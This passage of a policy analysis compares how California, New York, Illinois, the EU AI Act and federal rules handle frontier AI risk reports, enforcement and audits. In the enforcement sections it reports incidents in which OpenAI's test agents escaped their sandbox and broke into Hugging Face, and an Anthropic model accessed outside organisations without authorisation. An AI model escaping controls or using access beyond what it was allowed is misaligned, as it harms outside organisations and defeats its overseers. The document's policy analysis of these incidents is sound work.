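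However, this ground mostly penalises bad testing, and the developer in the example tested its model properly. If its framework sets the earlier threshold of 20 tasks without safeguards, and the developer ran that test and applied the prescribed safeguards before publishing "low risk", it complied with the framework. It would have breached the framework by testing only the public app, or by omitting the safeguard status of any result if the framework had committed it to publishing that information.

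The two grounds can overlap, because a large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. If it skipped testing the model without safeguards but wrote "we assessed the model under our framework", the attorney general could challenge both the skipped test and the statement.

The first public complaint of this kind came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

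OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It judged from indirect tests and its internal experts' opinion that the model lacked such autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

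The argument therefore depended on an assumption about the model's abilities, which the public could debate only because OpenAI had disclosed it. If OpenAI had written just "we followed our framework", the Midas Project would have had much less to challenge. A company's lawyers might wrongly conclude that disclosing less is safer. If OpenAI's explanation changed what the framework required, it could also count as a material modification that OpenAI had to publish and justify, but no such duty applies if it only clarified the text.

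Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. But loose wording makes even these requirements hard to enforce. If a court found OpenAI's reading plausible, it would be unlikely to fine the company for failing to follow a different one.

### How anyone would find out

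An attorney general can't act on an omission that nobody notices. Outside evaluators may expose one if they publish their own test conditions, as SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute have done for OpenAI's models. Otherwise, an employee is the most likely person to reveal it.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or poses a specific and substantial danger. They don't have to be right, which helps because the law on omissions is unsettled. If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large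 developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern.

SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably cover a scientist who ran the novice tests, but probably not an editor in the communications team who was told to delete the sentence about safeguards. Late amendments narrowed who is eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The editor could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

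The duty to keep unredacted text for five years is less useful here, because it does not clearly cover an early draft from which someone cut the sentence about safeguards. The attorney general could demand surviving drafts and test records in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

### California's audit laws of September 2026

An independent auditor could find omissions without waiting for a whistleblower. Newsom signed two AI auditing laws on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it thought California would create its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready.

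California's SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. It does not require developers to hire one. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a clause saying the law does not require companies to undergo an audit before developing, deploying or operating a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

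The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits after that. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must state whether the company followed its own safety protocols, where these fall within the audit's scope. The auditor must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. This duty to disclose test conditions is more explicit than any that SB 53 imposes on developers. But the auditor gives the report to the company that commissioned it, and the law requires neither of them to publish it or send it to the state.

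Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 is a state law, so an audit of whether a developer follows its frontier AI framework should qualify, and an audit of how it prepares its transparency reports probably would too. An earlier version of SB 813 defined the audit as a check on whether the model itself met minimum safety requirements, but legislators narrowed this to a check on internal systems. Under the final definition, an auditor might confirm that managers had approved the "low risk" summary without checking whether it was misleading.

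The laws could still matter in a lawsuit. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If an auditor had warned the developer that readers would misunderstand "low risk", and the developer published the phrase anyway, the good-faith exception would be much harder to claim. A favorable audit would make it easier to claim. A company that suspects its report is thin may therefore prefer not to commission an audit, which is optional.

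Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California and New York laws are a first step towards future audit requirements. Another California law from the same session already requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### The enforcement record

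By early December 2026, there was no public sign that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sought a penalty under SB 53. New York's attorney general can't bring a case until the RAISE Act takes effect in January. Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the Midas Project's complaint. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that Bonta was also building an AI accountability program, but the case he was pursuing concerned sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot.

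The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents drew a stronger official response, much of it under other laws. On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They cited consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, told the company to preserve its records on the safety of its evaluations, and asked it to stop testing its models' advanced hacking skills until it could do so responsibly. Neither California's nor New York's attorney general signed. Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

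Bonta then opened his own investigation of the break-in, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. He may not need SB 53 for it, because OpenAI made binding security commitments to his office when it restructured in 2025, including an internal committee that reviews the safety of each model.

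SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most of the kinds listed in the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the threshold. In the same article, Wiener argues that Newsom should have accepted his original, stricter bill.

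KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the statute expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text is less clear. An incident is reportable, even if nobody is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking and did not expect the agents to escape. An official could therefore argue that the exclusion didn't apply, but would still have to prove deception and the higher risk.

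The reporting threshold also doesn't limit the rest of the statute. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI had promised particular precautions in its framework and failed to take them, Bonta could seek a fine even though the company had no duty to report the break-in. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI itself has asked the state to strengthen SB 53 since the break-in (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

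## Can the EU penalise an omitted assumption?

The European Commission probably can't fine a developer just for leaving an assumption out of its Model Report. The Model Report comes from the voluntary Code, while a fine must be based on the AI Act, which doesn't list the assumed attacker, access conditions or safeguard status among the things a provider must document. The Commission's easiest option is to ask for the missing assumption, then fine the developer if its answer is incomplete or misleading.

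### What the Act requires of every provider

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to keep up-to-date technical documentation on its model, including how it tested the model and what it found. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office on request, but need not submit it before then. The Act exempts many open-source models from this duty, but not those with systemic risk.

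*Annex XI*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lists the minimum contents. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must describe in detail its evaluation strategies and results, including its criteria, metrics and "methodology on the identification of limitations". "Where applicable", it must also describe in detail how it set up adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model, and how it adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning.

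*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also requires a provider to evaluate its model with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art", conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. The provider must also protect the model against cyberattack.

| Assumption | Closest requirement in the Act | What a provider might still leave out |
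|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Documenting adversarial testing; assessing the sources of systemic risk | The attacker's skill, money and time |
| Access conditions | Methods of distribution and licence | Tools, computing power and fine-tuning allowed in the tests |
| Safeguard status | Description of alignment and fine-tuning | Whether these and other protections were on in each test |

Annex XI uses the word "assumptions" once, in reference to the design of the model and its training. A developer would have to explain why it expected a training method to work, but not why it expected attackers to be novices.

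The Commission could still argue that the general wording covers safeguard status. Suppose the developer in the invented example documents 40 tasks and a score of 3, but not that the safeguards were on. The active safeguards are the most important limitation of the score, so a method for identifying limitations that missed them would be poor. The argument is weaker for the assumed attacker, because a provider can describe in detail what its testers did without specifying whom they were supposed to represent.

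Article 53 also lets the Commission amend Annex XI "in light of evolving technological developments". The Commission could therefore try to add the three assumptions to the annex without asking the EU's legislators to change the Act.

### What signing the Code changes

If a signatory's Model Report omits the comparison of risks with and without safeguards that the Code calls for, the Commission still has to show a breach of the Act itself. The omission would be useful evidence, though, because a signatory relies on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and one that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance some other way.

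Even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under Article 55, providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. Following such a standard creates a presumption of compliance, as far as the standard covers the provider's duties, but following the Code does not.

Non-signatories have to show compliance by other means and don't have to send a Model Report, so their assumptions may be harder to find. But Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that under the Commission's guidelines non-signatories will have to provide more detailed information, which could reveal those assumptions.

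Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, in addition to xAI. It isn't clear why the list is shorter. The safety and security chapter is probably irrelevant to most of the 21, since it matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

Besides Meta, which Christoph calls the most prominent non-signatory, the September list lacked the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

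### Asking for the assumption

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool and says it may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient. An official who noticed that a report omitted the safeguard status would probably ask the provider about it. Article 53 requires providers to cooperate "as necessary", but it would be hard to base a fine on one unanswered question in a meeting.

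By contrast, Article 91 lets the European Commission formally request the documentation a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Suppose the Commission asks the developer in the example which protections were on when the novice attempted the 40 tasks, and how many tasks the novice completed without them. A complete answer would be that all the protections were on, and that the novice completed 22 tasks without them. "We used our standard production settings" would be incomplete because it omits the score without protections, and "we have no such result" would be false. The developer remains responsible for the answer even if its outside lawyers wrote it.

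The wording of the request therefore matters. If officials asked only for "a description of your biological evaluations", the developer could send the score of 3 and argue that it had answered. Officials would need to suspect that an assumption was missing before they could ask for it specifically.

It is harder to penalise an omission if nobody had requested the Model Report. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows a fine where a provider failed to comply with an Article 91 request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". On their own, the quoted words could cover any information a provider sends, including a Model Report. But Article 91 requires a formal request to mention the same fine, which suggests that the fine applies only to answers to such requests. A provider would have good grounds to insist on this narrower reading.

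### Testing the model and restricting it

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the Office may first discuss internal testing and safeguards with the provider, and it could ask about assumptions again then.

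Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access can cover model weights, source code and every level available to the company's own employees. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to stop logging what the evaluators do. In the example, officials could ask for the version without safeguards, repeat the 40 tasks with their own novice, and perhaps record something close to 22. They would then have the missing result even if the developer had never produced it.

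The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work, but must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but could be awkward to apply, because many of the people best able to test these models test them for the companies that make them.

The next power is to request measures. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to:

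- comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter concerns representatives in the EU for foreign providers);
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The first item does not include Article 55. The Commission could therefore request that a provider complete its technical documentation, but it could not as easily use this power to make the provider redo a risk assessment that considered only novices. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya supports a broader reading, because it describes requests for measures as a way to enforce "the obligations" in general, but a recital can't add Article 55 to the list.

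A missing assumption alone would rarely justify taking a model off the market, but it might start a chain of events that would. If an evaluation showed that novices could easily bypass the safeguards and complete 22 tasks, the Commission could request better safeguards and, if necessary, restrict sales until the provider had installed them. The provider could instead offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission could make them binding.

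In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely on first examination. Omitting the safeguard status from a report would be unlikely to meet that test unless officials also had evidence of danger.

### Which article a fine would rest on

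Article 101 has four grounds for fines. The table applies them to different versions of the example.

| What the developer does | Duty at issue | Ground for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Omits safeguard status from its Model Report but records it in its technical documentation | The Code only | Doubtful, unless the Commission can punish incomplete information it did not request |
| Omits it from the technical documentation too | Article 53 and Annex XI | Article 101(1)(a), infringing the Act |
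| Never tests the model without safeguards | Article 55 | Article 101(1)(a) |
| Answers a formal question with only the score of 3 | Article 91 | Article 101(1)(b), incomplete or misleading information |
| Ignores a request to complete its documentation | Article 93 | Article 101(1)(c), failing to comply with a requested measure |
| Refuses to let evaluators use the version without safeguards | Article 92 | Article 101(1)(d), failing to give access |

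The case in the fourth row would be the simplest to prove. The Commission would need only its question, the answer and the developer's test records, and wouldn't have to establish what "state of the art" means.

The maximum fine on every ground is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to supply information or access, but Article 101, as amended to 27 July 2026, contains no such limit.

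The Commission must show that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", so good faith is not a complete defence. A provider that honestly thought officials would know the safeguards were on could still have been negligent in not mentioning it. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments made under the Code. Article 101 doesn't specify whether those commitments should lower or raise the fine. A signatory would argue that signing should lower it, and the Commission could reply that breaking a commitment makes the infringement worse.

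Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act. Each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years, so a developer could still be fined in the 2030s for an omission in a 2026 report.

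### Vague duties, secrecy and limited staff

Several of the Act's duties are hard to apply to a particular omission. Annex XI requires the information it lists only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a developer could make the same circular argument as under the Code, that a low-risk model needs less detail.

The phrase "state of the art" is more useful to the Commission. Anthropic and OpenAI often disclose which safeguards were on in their tests, and the Code calls for comparing results with safeguards on and off, so a provider would struggle to argue that testing both ways is unusual. It would have a better argument about the assumed attacker, because even those companies describe the attacker in only a few words. It could also point out that Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols", while GovAI found in October that methods and baselines for biological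 tests still varied widely.

Confidentiality makes omissions harder to discover. Articles 53 and 55 place the information officials obtain, including trade secrets, under the confidentiality rules of Article 78. A researcher who suspects that "low risk" means "low risk with the safeguards on" cannot read the Model Report to check, so most of the checking is left to the AI Office. Confidentiality also has a benefit, because a company may tell officials how attackers got past a filter if it trusts them to keep the details private.

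Some people outside the Office can still help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure reporting tool for people who work with providers. The communications editor in the earlier example, whom California's special protections probably wouldn't cover, could use it. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel for reporting suspected infringements. They also receive documentation meant to give them a good understanding of the model's limitations, so they may notice if that documentation omits test conditions. Outside researchers have a less certain route, because the general complaint tool covers AI systems that the Office supervises and doesn't clearly cover a report on a model that lacks detail.

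Enforcement also depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff to check the reports. Before enforcement began, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph considers the Office significantly under-resourced and cites the organisation Pour Demain's recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has been adding staff, according to the headline of Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and it can consult the scientific panel's 60 independent experts. The Office can notice within a few minutes that a report omits safeguard status, but repeating a developer's tests takes a specialist team, so it probably can't do that for many models a year.

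### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major cases concern the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

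According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the European Commission did not name the recipients of its August requests for information, and it had not written to some providers because it was already in close contact with them. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

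OpenAI and Anthropic had by then given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), who relays a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies.

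On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. As of 6 December, it had not announced any. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

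Any fine may take a long time. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against several large platforms soon after the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to them. None of those proceedings led to a fine in the first year.

The companies may also be able to argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as an open question. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes a further exclusion in Article 2(8). Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover testing. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased research model, which fits the exclusion well.

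The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, and that this wording would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI could answer that "development" refers to flaws that arise in development and cause harm after release. The Commission would have an easier case if any of the agents ran on a model already on the market, because the exclusion would not apply to that model.

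The European Commission might also rely on its own earlier guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A provider can count as having placed a model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but the guidance explains that it does not extend to models with systemic risk. This would help the Commission most if a company were using agents for its everyday work, since a security test is harder to describe as putting a system into service.

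None of these accounts mentions the contents of the companies' Model Reports, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission pursues that theory, it will have to find out what each company assumed about its agents' ability to reach the internet, and a Model Report is an obvious place to look. Any fine would then probably be for making a bad assumption, whether or not the company had written it down.

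## How uniform are the duties across jurisdictions?

California and New York impose nearly the same duties. The EU Code, which applies only to signatories, calls for much more detail, but most of it goes only to officials. The table below compares what each text requires from a large developer. "Expressly required" means the text names the item. "Indirectly required" means a developer would probably have to reveal the item to meet some other duty.

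| | EU Code | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse the model | Indirectly required | Not required | Indirectly required, if a framework "in detail" must cover it |
| Who might steal the weights | Expressly required | Not required | Indirectly required, on the same condition |
| Access conditions | Expressly required for product versions and testers' access | Indirectly required, through restrictions on use | Indirectly required, through restrictions on use |
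| Safeguard status | Expressly required, as a comparison of risks | Not required | Indirectly required, if a framework "in detail" must cover it |
| Recipient | Expressly required: the AI Office, and the public only where necessary | Expressly required: the public | Expressly required: the public |
| Timing | Expressly required: by market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Expressly required: by deployment | Expressly required: by deployment |
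| Updates when the risk changes | Expressly required | Not required, unless the developer substantially modifies the model | Not required, unless the developer substantially modifies the model |
| Notice of redactions in the public text | Not required | Expressly required | Expressly required |

A developer in either state can still bind itself to more by making precise promises in its own framework.

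### The same omission in three places

Suppose the developer in the invented example publishes "low risk" without mentioning safeguards. Its report probably contains every item California requires, although "low risk" may be misleading. A New York official could also ask why the developer's framework doesn't explain how it treats safeguards in testing. If the developer sends the AI Office the same finding, still without mentioning safeguards, it departs from the Code.

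The documents can also come to differ after release. If someone publishes a reliable jailbreak two months later, the developer may have to revise its EU Model Report, but it can leave its California transparency report as it is because the model has not changed. The California report would then still give a rating that the developer had withdrawn in the EU. If an executive repeated the old rating in an interview, the attorney general could challenge that as a new statement, but would find it harder to challenge the developer for leaving the old report online.

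The Model Report might still help a case in California. The AI Office must keep it confidential, but the attorney general could demand the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. A developer that had told European officials about the novice's score of 22 without safeguards would struggle to argue that it had innocently thought the score unimportant.

### Different risks and different attackers

The states' definition of "catastrophic risk" and the Code's definition of "systemic risk" overlap most on weapons. For cyberattacks, a developer may have to assume a different attacker in each document, because the Code covers a model that helps skilled criminals carry out attacks they direct themselves, and the states' definition seems to exclude such a model.

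A developer could therefore rate cyber risk as low in its transparency report, where it considered only a model acting alone, and as high in its Model Report, where it considered skilled criminals. Both ratings could be correct, but a reader who saw both would think the developer had contradicted itself unless each document identified the attacker.

The Code's definition is broader in most respects, but the state laws cover some models earlier. The summaries they require on internal use include models that a developer never releases, while a Model Report is due only around the time a model goes on the market.

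### Two reports under one statute

Reports can be hard to compare even within one state, because each large developer sets its own thresholds. One developer might apply the earlier threshold of 20 tasks to a novice using the model without safeguards, and the model in the example would cross it. Another might apply the same threshold to a skilled team using the public app, and the model might not cross it if the filters held. In that case, both developers could report accurately on identical models, but only the first would report a crossed threshold.

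There is a case for allowing this. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the state laws, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A legislature that had fixed a threshold in 2025 might well have chosen a test that every new model now passes. But this flexibility leaves the public unable to compare developers.

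Signatories of the Code also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. This causes fewer problems for the AI Office, which can compare two Model Reports and ask each company for the supporting records.

### Illinois's law

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Law firms describe its effect on uniformity differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork.

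On assumptions, Illinois's law closely follows California's. It requires the same seven basic items in a transparency report and the same four summaries from large developers, and it defines catastrophic risk in the same way. It also includes California's clause encouraging, but not requiring, best practice. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, which is California's wording and weaker than New York's. None of these requirements makes a developer state what attacker it assumed or the status of its safeguards.

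The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many of its duties starting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, but the clause on transparency reports has no later start date, so it seems to apply from 2027. If so, large developers would have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois would not require for another year. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which a company that complies with California's law already has, so such a company could not easily claim that it had no assessments to summarize.

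The Act adds a requirement that could matter for assumptions. Large developers must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", so researchers could use software to collect and compare every developer's summaries. The requirement concerns only the format, though, and the Act doesn't specify any fields, so a text file containing "the risk is low" might comply. An official could sensibly argue that the purpose also calls for disclosing test conditions, because nobody can verify a claim without knowing them.

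### What an outside audit would catch

Illinois's larger addition is a mandatory annual audit, which California's 2026 audit laws do not require. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

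The auditor checks compliance with the law, so it could not fault a developer for leaving out an item the law doesn't require. If the developer in the example published the 29-word summary, the auditor might confirm that all four required summaries were there and raise no objection.

But the same section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, which should include test records if it is checking whether "low risk" is misleading. The auditor would then find the scores of 3 and 22 and have to decide whether publishing neither was a material deviation from the Act. This is better than waiting for a whistleblower. How much it helps will depend on whether auditors test compliance with the ban or accept a manager's assurance that the report is accurate.

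Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The audit clause gives neither a general right to see the full version. The report must describe the audit's methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers should learn whether the auditor looked at the test records. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports might not appear until 2029.

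Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Failing to have an audit counts as a violation. Since a company usually publishes one report for the whole country, a single misleading sentence could in principle lead to a fine in each of the three states, with a combined maximum of $3 million for first violations.

### Whether one document can serve everyone

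A developer could legally use one document for all these laws. The states accept a system card that contains the required items, and the Code lets a signatory give the AI Office access to its Model Report through a public link. But the developer would then have to publish everything the AI Office is entitled to see, including details of its security and random samples of outputs from its weapons tests. Some of those samples might be dangerous to publish.

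More practically, a developer could write one text and produce two versions. The full version would be the Model Report, plus the basic items that the states require, such as the supported languages. The public version would redact the sensitive passages, with a notice explaining each redaction. It could also serve as the Code's public summary, and the developer could extract the four state summaries into a machine-readable file for Illinois.

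The states' rules permit a developer to publish a single text with redactions. This would be better for readers than a separate public report, because they would see where the developer had withheld something. But the redaction rules already favor leaving sensitive facts out, so a developer may prefer a short public report. A long public document also gives an attorney general more statements to challenge.

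Even a willing developer would have to manage a few differences:

- It would need to label each finding as catastrophic or systemic risk, since the same test can matter for one and not the other.
- It could not use the Code's 15-day extension for the parts that the states require by deployment.
- It would have to decide whether to publish each update it sent to the AI Office. If it did not, the two versions would gradually diverge.

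Legislators could reduce the paperwork by recognizing each other's rules. A separate Illinois bill, introduced in February 2026, would do this for one of its main duties. A developer would be treated as complying with that duty if it had a substantially similar safety protocol and agreed to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. A suitable agreement with a federal agency would also count. The Act that Pritzker signed has no such clause for the EU.

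Such recognition would save companies work, but the public could lose information if it also replaced the transparency report. The AI Office would still receive a detailed account of the tests, while people in Illinois would get a summary only where the Code required one.

### Federal attempts to preempt the state laws

The federal government could remove the state duties altogether. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Congress had passed a law to do so, but the Trump administration and some members of Congress had been trying to limit state AI regulation for a year.

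In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a national AI policy and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That case concerns a different kind of law, so a victory for xAI would not automatically invalidate SB 53.

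The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption effort since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It is right that an executive order can't do this by itself, but a federal agency's regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency the necessary authority.

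Congress could settle the matter by statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The preemption would cover state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). SB 53 and the laws modeled on it would be obvious candidates for preemption because they regulate how developers manage risk.

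If Congress preempted the transparency reports without replacing them, developers could still publish system cards voluntarily, and signatories would still send Model Reports to the AI Office. European officials would have a stronger claim to know a model's test conditions than anyone in the United States. Singer and colleagues see gathering evidence as the aim of SB 53, and a three-year suspension would also interrupt that work just as New York and Illinois were starting.

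SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, though this exception adds little because the US Constitution would produce the same result. It also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. The contract exception could matter more, because a contract can take effect without a vote in Congress.

Illinois lets developers follow designated federal rules instead of its own. Its emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it has equivalent incident reporting, requires independent audits and addresses catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. A developer that opts in is deemed to comply with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. These conditions do not expressly require the federal rules to include a public transparency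 report. A developer could therefore argue that federal compliance excused it from publishing one, although the agency could refuse to treat rules without public reporting as substantially equivalent.

### The federal framework for access to models

The federal government is also setting up its own way to learn about frontier models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

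Under the order, the government asks for access to the model. The order does not mention a risk report. Access could be more useful to officials than a list of assumptions, because they could choose the attacker, tools and safeguards for their own tests. But the benchmarking process covers only cyber capabilities, so the order provides no similar check on whether a novice could get help with a biological weapon. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so the public does not see the results or the assumptions behind them.

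It is unknown whether the framework asks developers for anything else. In early August, a White House official said the document was complete (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but three unnamed sources said the White House did not plan to release it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Companies saw it at a meeting where they could not scan or photograph it, and the final version had no process for reporting incidents publicly (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). People in the industry still had basic questions about how to engage with the government, who would review the models, and which models were covered.

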